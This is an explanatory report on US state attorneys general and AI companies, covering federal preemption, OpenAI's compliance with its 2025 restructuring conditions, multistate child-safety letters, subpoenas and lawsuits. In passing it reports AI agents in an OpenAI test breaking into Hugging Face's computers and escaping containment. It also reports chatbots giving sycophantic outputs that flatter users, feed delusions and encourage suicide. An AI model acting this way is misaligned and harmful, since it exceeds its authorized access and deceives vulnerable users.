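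The First Amendment is a better defense against some disclosure laws. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. A developer might argue that a required report on catastrophic risk similarly forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. States would answer that test results and incident reports are facts. The defense is weak in a deception case because the Constitution does not protect fraud. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003) by letting an attorney general sue fundraisers for misleading donors. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are.

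Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. It overrides inconsistent state law, so it has blocked many lawsuits against social media companies. But a chatbot composes its own answers, and the law does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection, although the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question. Section 230 would be even less useful to a company whose AI agents broke into someone else's computers, since a lawsuit over the break-in would not be about publishing.

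The Constitution also limits how Congress can preempt state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot simply forbid state legislatures to pass laws. A federal law that preempts state rules must regulate private parties, for example by setting duties for them or giving them a right to act free of those rules. The FRONTIER Act clearly sets duties for developers. A moratorium without federal rules would be easier to challenge in court, though its defenders could argue that it gives companies a temporary right to act free of state rules.

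### The attorneys general's reply

Attorneys general organized against the first moratorium within days. Their letter to Congress was dated 16 May 2025, according to the Office of the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition* (2025). The attorneys general of Colorado, Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont led the effort, and the Washington State Office of the Attorney General counted 40 in the group. They objected most strongly to the lack of any replacement for state rules. A ban on state action "while Congress fails to act in this area is irresponsible", they wrote, as quoted by StateScoop.

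The second letter, on 25 November, had 36 signatories. They urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defense bill, as quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). They warned about scams, delusional chatbot output and inappropriate conversations with children, argued that states could respond to such problems faster than Congress, and offered to work with Congress on federal rules. Bonta signed this letter and also sent his own, according to State AG Report's *Bipartisan AGs Urge Congress to Shut Down Federal AI Preemption*.

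The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists signatories from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Idaho, Louisiana and South Carolina signed alongside California and New York, which made it hard to dismiss the letter as Democratic opposition to Trump. Florida, Alabama and Iowa did not sign, though their attorneys general all acted against OpenAI the following year, using general powers that a moratorium might well have left intact.

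The signatories predictably opposed losing their own authority, but they were right that the 2025 proposals would have removed state protections without adding federal ones. That objection does not apply to the FRONTIER Act, which would impose federal duties and let attorneys general help enforce them. Their point about speed still applies, because Congress might take years to update a federal standard that had become too weak. Floor preemption would let states act in the meantime, but someone would have to decide whether each state law was "more protective". If courts decided, a developer could challenge every new state law and litigate for years.

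## Has OpenAI kept the conditions it accepted in 2025?

Congress has not overridden the agreements that OpenAI made with California and Delaware in October 2025, so OpenAI still has to follow them. It has kept most of the conditions that outsiders can easily check. For example, its headquarters are still in California, and it has appointed a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. Critics dispute whether OpenAI puts safety ahead of profit and whether it gives the foundation enough staff. The public has almost no evidence about whether OpenAI has kept many of the other conditions, including the contract that lets the Safety and Security Committee block a model.

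### The record, condition by condition

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 conditions in the California memorandum. It found OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight. It suspected breaches of three, considered one partly kept, and left the other three open. Although the group had campaigned against the restructuring, it did not accuse OpenAI of a definite breach of any condition. But it presumed compliance mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach, and many of these breaches would happen in private.

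Later that month OpenAI filled the seat for a second separate director, which settled one of the open questions. By early December the conditions stood roughly as follows:

| Condition (California paragraph) | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters stay in California (1) | Kept | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
| Foundation appoints the company's directors (2) | Kept | The foundation still holds the Class N shares |
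| Company and foundation share one unchanged mission (3) | Kept | Neither has announced a change, though critics object to how OpenAI now words it |
| Company adopts the OpenAI Charter (4) | Kept in form only | The charter is still online, but OpenAI has not explained how it would stop competing and help another project |
| Foundation's directors serve the mission (5) | Unknown | Board discussions are private |
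| Charitable assets stay in California (6) | Unknown | No sign of a move |
| Foundation approves major corporate changes (7) | Unknown | No sign of an unapproved change |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions (8) | Disputed | The company's charter has the rule, but critics doubt that directors follow it |
| Committee has a contractual approval right (9) | Unknown | The contract is secret |
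| Committee's chair is not a company director (10) | Kept | Zico Kolter still chairs it |
| Committee can halt a release (11) | Kept | Kolter testified about two formal requests for delay |
| Company reduces risks to teenagers (12) | Disputed | OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT; Florida's lawsuit calls its protections inadequate |
| Company gives the foundation staff and resources (13) | Disputed | No public sign of staff who oversee the company |
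| Second director serves only the foundation (14) | Kept | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| Most company directors are independent (15) | Kept in form only | Only Sam Altman is a manager, but several others have business ties to OpenAI |
| Conflict policies and independent board committees (16) | Unknown | OpenAI has not named the committees' members |
| Annual public report (17) | Unknown | None by September 2026 |
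| Regular meetings with the states (18) | Unknown | Both sides keep them private |
| 21 days' notice of certain changes (19) | Unknown | No known event has required it |
| Training for directors on both boards (21) | Unknown | OpenAI has not confirmed it |

The foundation's control through the Class N shares looks secure for now, but new investors have probably diluted its financial stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that the foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22% if all that money bought new shares. Removing a director against the foundation's wishes would then take roughly 86% of the votes held by other shareholders, down from about 90% when the deal closed.

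OpenAI has also reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own stake would come from new shares or from shares that investors or the foundation already hold. If the foundation gave up shares, it would be handing over charitable property, and the attorneys general would have good reason to object.

### Paul Christiano and the two boards

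By late October 2026, OpenAI needed a foundation director besides Kolter who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, more than six weeks early. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on the same problem.

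Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee, so both directors who serve only the foundation now sit on it. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation noted that he is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. In that role he will recuse himself from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

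Paragraph 14 did not require any expertise in AI safety, and OpenAI could have complied by moving one of its existing directors off the company's board. By appointing a safety researcher, it did more than it had promised. *OpenAI Report Card*, which a group of critics published a year after the agreements, described the appointment as coming "at the last minute" and suggested that it was a public relations move during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. Six weeks is not the last minute. The attack may well have influenced the choice, but adding a safety researcher to the safety committee is a sensible response to a safety failure.

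The appointment did little to separate the two boards. In July, OpenAI had added two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both. Nine of the foundation's eleven directors therefore serve on both boards. If the company wanted the foundation to approve a change to its charter, the other two, Christiano and Kolter, could object, but they could not stop it.

### Release decisions and training pauses

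Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 is the best evidence about the committee's work. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested" that OpenAI delay a model, and that at other times its requests for more data before its final review had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back.

This counts against Robert Weissman's claim that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The committee also existed before the 2025 agreements, so the delays Kolter described may be unrelated to them. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI has not revealed whether the contract that gives the committee its approval right is still in place.

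Even less is known about decisions made during training. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training and testing of Astra, a model it had not yet released, because it had decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and paused training again from 25 September to 1 October. The committee's part in these pauses is unclear. The memorandum lets the committee oversee model development as well as releases, so the committee could plausibly have required the pauses. If OpenAI's managers decided alone, the pauses are evidence of their caution but little evidence of whether the states' conditions work.

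OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier failures to contain its agents. The group considers the attack a possible breach of paragraph 8, which requires directors to consider only the mission when making safety decisions. The group noted that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to a test in late June but advised that stopping the test "was not required".

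This looks like bad judgment, but it is weak evidence of a breach. Paragraph 8 is about what directors may consider, and these decisions may never have reached the board. If they did, minutes or emails might show whether the directors weighed stockholders' financial interests, but neither the memorandum nor Delaware's statement requires OpenAI to publish those records.

OpenAI's own safety rules were also out of date. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release, and it promises to review the framework at least once a year. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it for 17 months, so it did not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. The memorandum does not require a particular framework, so the delay probably did not breach the agreement. But employees who relied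 on the framework would not have learned that the committee could overrule them.

### Staff for the foundation

Under paragraph 13, the company must give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of the foundation's staff help oversee the company. The foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it announced work mainly on grants or general operations. The foundation still had no chief executive in September.

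In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is less than 1% of the value of its stake, although the memorandum sets no minimum. At the Musk trial two months later, Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The foundation does not run safety research, but his description leaves out the Safety and Security Committee, which was the main reason for keeping safety powers in the nonprofit.

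A breach of paragraph 13 would be hard to prove. The company would have a serious problem if the foundation asked for ten safety researchers and it refused, but it may have broken no promise if the foundation never asked. The complaint would then be that the foundation's directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board, were neglecting their own duties.

### Conflicts of interest

A majority of the company's directors must be independent. Altman is the only one who works for the company, so OpenAI easily complies under a narrow definition of independence. But in September, Not For Private Gain counted six of the foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and all six also sit on the company's board. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Vélez and Vince run Nubank and the bank BNY, both of which are OpenAI customers. The company's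 board decides whether directors with such ties count as independent, and OpenAI has not explained what standard it uses.

About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups skeptical of AI, asked Bonta to investigate the contract. Ten state attorneys general have separately asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock-market listings, to look at Altman's business dealings.

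A director can own part of a supplier without breaking the memorandum if he follows the company's conflict-of-interest policy. Such policies normally require him to disclose the investment and stay out of decisions about the supplier. OpenAI has not published the details of its policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether these three men followed it.

### Reports, meetings and notices

OpenAI had published no annual report by September 2026. Not For Private Gain expected the first one in late October, around the anniversary of the deal, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met that date. The group wanted the report to cover eight topics, including what OpenAI counts as a safety decision, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and how many people support the committee's work. It also wanted to know whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Answers to these questions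 would resolve several of the unknowns, but OpenAI could publish a much less informative report and still comply with the memorandum.

Neither OpenAI nor the states have disclosed how often they meet or what they discuss. Paragraph 18 also requires OpenAI to give Bonta timely information about its operations. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he accused it of stonewalling his investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI may have broken this promise too. But the accusation does not settle the matter, because a company can resist a subpoena on legal grounds and still answer questions at a quarterly meeting.

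OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). In August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing does not by itself require the foundation to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. The foundation would not have to give any notice if OpenAI sold ordinary shares without changing its mission, its headquarters, the Class N rights or who controls the company.

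Not For Private Gain identified no event that required notice and found that OpenAI had not amended the company's charter since the restructuring. A company has to file charter amendments with Delaware, so this is one of the few important facts that outsiders can check. Notices go to the attorneys general, so the public might not know if the foundation had sent one.

The group has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the committee's contractual rights and the Class N powers will survive a listing. The committee's rights may be more vulnerable, because Bonta is not guaranteed 21 days' notice of a change to the committee's authority.

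### The critics' report card

*OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI on the responsibilities that critics believe it has under the law and the memorandum. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI probably produced it. The card quotes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own, and an Economic Security Project press release describes a very similar letter from the coalition. In the letter described in the release, the coalition asked Bonta to judge whether OpenAI was following the memorandum closely enough to prevent conflicts of interest. It also asked for an independent valuation of the foundation's assets before any listing. Orson Aguilar, who helped write the April 2025 petition to Bonta, belongs to the coalition.

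On nonprofit control and board governance, the card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". This seems fair, since OpenAI gave the states the one extra director it had promised but the boards still overlap almost completely. However, Bonta and Jennings knew about the overlap in 2025 and accepted a condition that would barely reduce it, so OpenAI can reasonably answer that it did what they asked.

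The grade for AI safety is harsher, and the case for it is weaker. The critics make three main complaints:

1. OpenAI removed "safety" from its mission statement. This is a change in how the company describes itself. The mission in the 2025 agreements has not changed, and Not For Private Gain rated that condition as kept.
2. OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But the card's own explanation spreads the closures over about two years, and two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024. The most worrying case is the Preparedness team, which the critics say OpenAI dissolved just before the Hugging Face attack.
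3. The foundation may not have given its Safety and Security Committee enough staff, which the critics say the memorandum requires. Paragraph 13 is less specific than that, since it covers whatever the foundation reasonably needs for its mission. The complaint itself is reasonable.

The critics also wrote that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. They had opposed the arrangement from the start, so their grades are better read as an argument against OpenAI than as a neutral audit.

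OpenAI describes its record differently. When Christiano joined, the OpenAI Foundation said the appointment built on its commitments to the two states and credited the attorneys general with helping to strengthen its governance. It wrote that it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. The critics replied that OpenAI's own reforms were still voluntary.

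### Subpoenas, and no lawsuit over the conditions

Delaware has started its own investigation. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that the state's Department of Justice, which Jennings heads, had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. A general Delaware statute lets the attorney general subpoena evidence in matters of public peace, safety and justice, so Jennings could subpoena OpenAI without accusing it of breaking her conditions. It is unclear whether she relied on that statute, whether the subpoena invokes the Statement of No Objection, or exactly which documents she wants.

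The legal basis affects what she can ask for. In a consumer-protection case, she would mainly want to know what OpenAI told the public about its testing and whether that was true. Investigating the foundation would test the 2025 conditions more directly, because she could ask for the committee's minutes and find out what Kolter knew before the attack.

Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena about a month earlier for details about the security of its models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Both offices already had a right to regular meetings with OpenAI. They may have used subpoenas because they had not learned enough from the meetings, or because they wanted documents they could use in court.

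Neither state appears to have gone to court to enforce the conditions. The California Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in the San Francisco court that would hear a dispute over the memorandum, but he sued under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute. That was probably easier, because he can seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law and the memorandum sets none.

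Bonta and Jennings know much more than the public about whether OpenAI has kept the conditions. OpenAI had to send the committee's contract to the attorney general, and both offices know whether the meetings took place and whether any notices arrived. Outsiders can't tell why neither has sued over the conditions. OpenAI may have kept them, or the attorneys general may have thought other claims would be easier to win.

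## Do child-safety warnings from many states change what companies do?

Bonta and Jennings could bargain with OpenAI because it needed something from them. Most attorneys general lack that leverage over AI companies, and they have usually started by writing letters about children. Between August 2025 and January 2026, three large groups of attorneys general warned AI companies about harm to children and other users. Several companies then introduced parental controls, age checks or limits on what teenagers could do with a chatbot. The letters may have sped up some of these changes, but families' lawsuits and press investigations explain most of them better. The letters probably mattered more as preparation for a subpoena to OpenAI in June 2026 and lawsuits by eight states that October.

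### Four letters

| Date | Signers | Recipients | What the signers wanted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | 13 AI companies | Put children's safety first | None |
| 5 September 2025 | California and Delaware | OpenAI's board | Make ChatGPT safer, especially for young users | No fixed date |
| 9 December 2025 | 42 attorneys general | The same 13 companies | 16 safeguards against harmful outputs | 16 January 2026 |
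| 23 January 2026 | 35 attorneys general | xAI | Stop Grok from making sexual images of real people without their consent | Immediate action |

In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to flirt and role-play romantically with children. Eleven days later, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and 12 other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and makers of companion chatbots such as Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. The attorneys general wrote that Meta's chatbots seemed to be doing things their jurisdictions' criminal laws prohibit, and that the companies had a legal obligation to children as consumers (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025).

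The signers set the standard "Don't hurt kids" but did not ask for any particular safeguard. They ended the letter with the warning "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged in its announcement that the letter proposed no specific enforcement actions.

Bonta and Jennings had both signed that letter, but they could put much more pressure on OpenAI by themselves. They wrote to its board after meeting its lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They called the recent deaths of chatbot users "unacceptable" (MLex, 2025) and reminded the board that the recapitalization was "subject to review". The law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* quotes them as saying that OpenAI had to make sure it did no harm before it got to benefiting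 humanity.

The December letter was far more detailed. Its 42 signers, led by the attorneys general of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts, were worried about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, even when they are paranoid or suicidal. The signers blamed such outputs partly on a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they like. Giving too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings can teach a model to flatter.

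The Iowa Attorney General (2025) published the full letter, with its 16 demands. Some would be fairly easy to meet, such as putting a permanent warning next to the box where users type. Others would change how a company develops and releases models:

- test models for harmful sycophancy before release, and commit publicly to releasing safety test results before a rollout;
- recall a product if the company cannot stop the dangerous outputs;
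- keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to raise revenue;
- let independent researchers test models before release and publish what they find without the company's approval;
- keep a public log of incidents and tell users directly if a harmful output may have affected them.

The signers warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state laws on product defects, failure to warn, deceptive practices and children's privacy. They said companies might also be criminally liable, since many states make it a crime to encourage someone to commit one. Several states license mental health professionals, so the signers argued that it could be illegal for a chatbot to give therapy. California did not sign this letter, but Delaware did, six weeks after Jennings agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring.

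In January 2026, a group led by the attorneys general of Connecticut, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Utah wrote to xAI about Grok's sexual images, partly blaming xAI's own choices, including a "spicy mode" (State AG Report, *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*). The group asked how xAI would remove Grok's ability to make such images, delete the existing ones and suspend the users responsible (Digital Policy Alert, *35 State Attorneys General sent letter to xAI regarding nonconsensual intimate images*). California Attorney General Bonta had already gone further by demanding an immediate stop, days after opening a formal investigation (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*).

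### What a letter can do without binding anyone

A warning letter from an attorney general can help the state later in court, because many statutes set heavier penalties for a company that acted knowingly. The letter itself creates no legal duty, so a company does not break the law by ignoring it.

Arizona's consumer fraud law, for example, lets the state collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was the kind the law prohibits. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, signed the August 2025 letter and sued OpenAI in October 2026, so she can tell the judge that her office had warned OpenAI more than a year before suing.

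OpenAI could reasonably answer that the August letter gave it little information about ChatGPT, because the letter went to 13 companies with very different products and was mostly about Meta's. The December letter is better evidence that the companies receiving it knew about the risk. Its signers described individual deaths, explained how training can cause sycophancy, and cited OpenAI's own admission in May 2025 that such behavior can raise safety concerns.

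The December signers also asked each company to confirm its commitment to the safeguards and to meet with their offices. A broken promise would help a state in court. A refusal would also help, because it would show that the company had considered the problem and decided not to act. It is unclear how many of the 13 companies replied by the January deadline.

A company can also learn from a letter how many opponents it might face. William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, said the December letter represented the "bipartisan consensus of nearly every attorney general", as quoted by Inside Investigator. But by mid-October 2026, only six of the letter's signers, or one in seven, had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users. Nine states had sued in all, counting Florida. One of them, Kansas, had signed neither the December letter nor the one in August.

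### What the companies changed

Companies that received the letters made a series of changes, mostly for teenagers. Each came at a time when the company was also under pressure from somewhere else:

| Change | Date | Most relevant letter | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta deletes its rule allowing romantic role-play with children | August 2025 | None; the 44-state letter came later | Questions from Reuters |
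| Meta stops its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers | Late August 2025 | 44-state letter, days earlier | Reuters investigation; Senate inquiry |
| OpenAI promises parental controls | 26 August 2025 | 44-state letter, one day earlier | The Raine family's lawsuit, filed the same day |
| OpenAI launches parental controls | 29 September 2025 | California and Delaware letter | Raine lawsuit; restructuring review |
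| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | November 2025 | 44-state letter | Families' lawsuits; federal and state inquiries |
| xAI restricts Grok's editing of photos of real people | January 2026 | None; the 35-state letter came later | Press reports; California's investigation; regulators abroad |
| OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | January 2026 | California and Delaware letter | Raine lawsuit; new California law |
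| OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | December letter | Lawsuits; 42-state subpoena; a California bill |

Two of these changes came before the multistate letters, so the letters did not cause them. Meta told Reuters that it had removed the rule on romantic role-play after the news agency asked about it. The attorneys general who wrote to xAI acknowledged that the company had already taken some steps.

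Adam Raine's death and the lawsuit over it are a more likely cause of OpenAI's parental controls than the August letter. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI said the same day that it would soon introduce parental controls. The 44 attorneys general had sent their letter only the day before, and a company is unlikely to plan a feature like that overnight.

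The September letter may have affected how quickly OpenAI delivered the controls. Altman and other senior executives met Bonta that month, and Bonta came away thinking OpenAI was working urgently. In Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), a Bloomberg interview, he said OpenAI had a reason besides safety to make changes, because he and Jennings were reviewing its restructuring. If he was right, much of the letter's influence came from the pending restructuring.

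Bonta also told Bloomberg that OpenAI should verify users' ages. OpenAI chose a weaker measure, software that predicts whether a user is under 18. The December letter did not prompt this plan, which OpenAI had announced in September. The main rollout began on 20 January 2026, four days after the letter's deadline.

Character.AI is the best example of states influencing a company. When it announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. Several states had been investigating it since a mother sued over her 14-year-old son's suicide in 2024. However, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI and six other chatbot companies in September 2025, so the company may have been thinking mainly of the federal inquiry. The states' investigation is also a more likely cause than their letter, because an investigation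 can end in a lawsuit, and this one required the company to deal with individual attorneys general's offices.

The prospect of new laws is another explanation for the changes companies made. In the week of the California and Delaware letter, two California bills on children and chatbots were close to passing, and tech groups preferred the milder one, SB 243, according to LexisNexis (2025). Bonta supported the stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have let his office seek up to $25,000 per violation. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 that October and vetoed AB 1064. The bills gave OpenAI reason to add safeguards early, both to prepare for a law and to persuade legislators that a stricter one was unnecessary.

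The same problem comes up with ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, when dozens of families were suing and 42 attorneys general were investigating. On 28 August, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, another bill on children's use of companion chatbots. A company that has already paid for safeguards may well want its competitors to pay for them too. Attorneys general also lobby for such bills, as Bonta did for AB 1064, so the states may have had some influence through the legislature even where their letters had none.

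Comparing the 13 recipients is a rough way to test whether the letters alone changed what companies did. All 13 got the same two letters, but the best-known changes came from Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, which were also dealing with lawsuits or scandals. If letters were enough, similar changes should have appeared at Perplexity or Nomi AI. This comparison could be misleading, because the companies with the most teenage users had the most to fix, journalists pay less attention to small companies, and Anthropic already required its users to be adults. The companies' internal emails would be much better evidence, and the states may eventually obtain some by subpoena.

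The changes also cover only part of what the states wanted. Companies gave parents more control and restricted some conversations with teenagers, but there is much less public evidence that the December letter changed how companies test or release models, the part that matters most for frontier AI safety.

### The subpoena from 42 states

On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation by 42 attorneys general. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of what the states wanted to know about: advertising, user engagement, health data, minors, seniors and "model sycophancy", which was the subject of the December letter.

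The number of states also matches the December letter, although the two groups may not have the same members. The states seem to have moved from asking companies to fix sycophancy to investigating what OpenAI knew about it. If documents on user engagement showed that OpenAI kept a flattering model because people spent more time with it, the states would have strong evidence that it had put revenue ahead of safety.

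The subpoena arrived days after OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The investigation could therefore deter investors before any state sues. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively". The coalition does not appear to have announced any findings by early December 2026.

### Eight lawsuits on one day

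Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own state court. They coordinated closely. The complaints share long identical passages and the same outside lawyers, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

The states' main claim is that OpenAI deceptively called ChatGPT safe, and "trustworthy and reliable", when it knew of serious dangers. Their examples include chats that encouraged suicide or violence, fed users' delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse OpenAI of making its models flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people would come to depend on them. In a second set of claims, the states allege that OpenAI collected data from children without proper consent, and Montana also sued under its privacy law.

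The complaints also touch on frontier safety. The states cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states argue that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety, partly through its nonprofit status and an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. States that never negotiated with OpenAI could therefore use its public commitments against it. If the company tells people that a nonprofit keeps it safe, for example, any attorney general can try to prove that claim misleading.

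The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). An Arizona court alone could order OpenAI to pay up to $750 million if it found the violations willful, counted them roughly as New Mexico's court did in the Meta case, and found that 75,000 people had used ChatGPT without a proper warning.

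OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company has a point, since an order against OpenAI would not protect a teenager who switched to another chatbot. But that is a better argument for passing a statute than for dismissing a deception case, because competitors' conduct would not excuse OpenAI if it misled parents in Iowa.

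All of the eight attorneys general except Mayes of Arizona are Republicans. Many more Democrats signed the 2025 letters, and some helped lead them, but most Democratic attorneys general did not join these lawsuits. They may be waiting for evidence from the 42-state investigation before deciding whether to sue.

OpenAI now has to defend similar claims in nine state courts, including Florida's. It would probably prefer a single federal court. But companies usually move state-law cases to federal court by showing that the two sides are citizens of different states, and a state does not count as a citizen for this purpose. Separate cases give the states nine chances to win, though OpenAI can use any early victory to persuade the other judges.

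Private cases are also moving forward. Bernard and Hendrix counted five new ones in the same week, including a proposed class action over children's data. A California court is already coordinating many of the earlier ones. The eight state cases were less than two months old in early December, and no judge appears to have ruled on their main claims.

### Character.AI and promises that may not survive a sale

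Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, asking for penalties and changes to how the company treated children. The same month, the company and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including the one over the 14-year-old's death. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October.

Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. They alleged that the company had marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment "despite knowing" that they posed serious safety risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They told the court and possible buyers that any sale had to deal with safety and privacy. They did not formally object to a sale but reserved the right to do so later.

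The filing showed that a company's voluntary changes may not outlast a sale. Character.AI had stopped minors from having open-ended chats, but the states warned that the restrictions were incomplete and not compulsory. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explained that a buyer could reverse them. The states had investigated the company while it adopted one of the strictest child-safety policies in the industry, and may have helped bring that policy about, but they still had no order that would bind the next owner.

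In November Character Technologies planned to auction its users' private chats, including those of 2.1 million minors. The only bidder it had disclosed was a company set up a day before Character Technologies chose it, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the plan. Maryland's Anthony Brown asked the court to change the terms of the auction, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella).

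The states' argument that Character.AI had promised never to sell this data matters because of federal bankruptcy law. A bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids it to hand over personal information normally cannot sell that information unless the sale fits the policy. For any other sale of the information, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, hold a hearing and consider whether the sale would break other laws. An attorney general can therefore use an old promise to users to influence the terms of a sale, even without a judgment against the company.

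Bankruptcy also limits what Kentucky can gain from its lawsuit. A state can usually keep enforcing its consumer laws against a bankrupt company and can get an order to stop illegal conduct, but it has to wait with the other creditors to collect a money judgment. The auction was due on 1 December, and it is unclear whether the court changed the terms of the sale or who, if anyone, bought the chats.

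### What the Meta settlement suggests about OpenAI

The states' case against Meta over children's safety on social media is the closest model for how the OpenAI lawsuits might end. It also began with a letter, sent in May 2021, in which 44 attorneys general urged Facebook, as Meta was then called, to drop a planned version of Instagram for children. Facebook paused the project that September, two weeks after the Wall Street Journal began publishing the company's internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. The letter may have helped, but as with the chatbots, press coverage was the more immediate pressure.

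A group of states announced an investigation of Meta in November 2021, and 42 attorneys general sued the company in October 2023. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* instead says that the states' approach "won $942 million from Meta". That figure is the sum of the two New Mexico awards, $375 million and $567 million, so it probably refers to that case alone.

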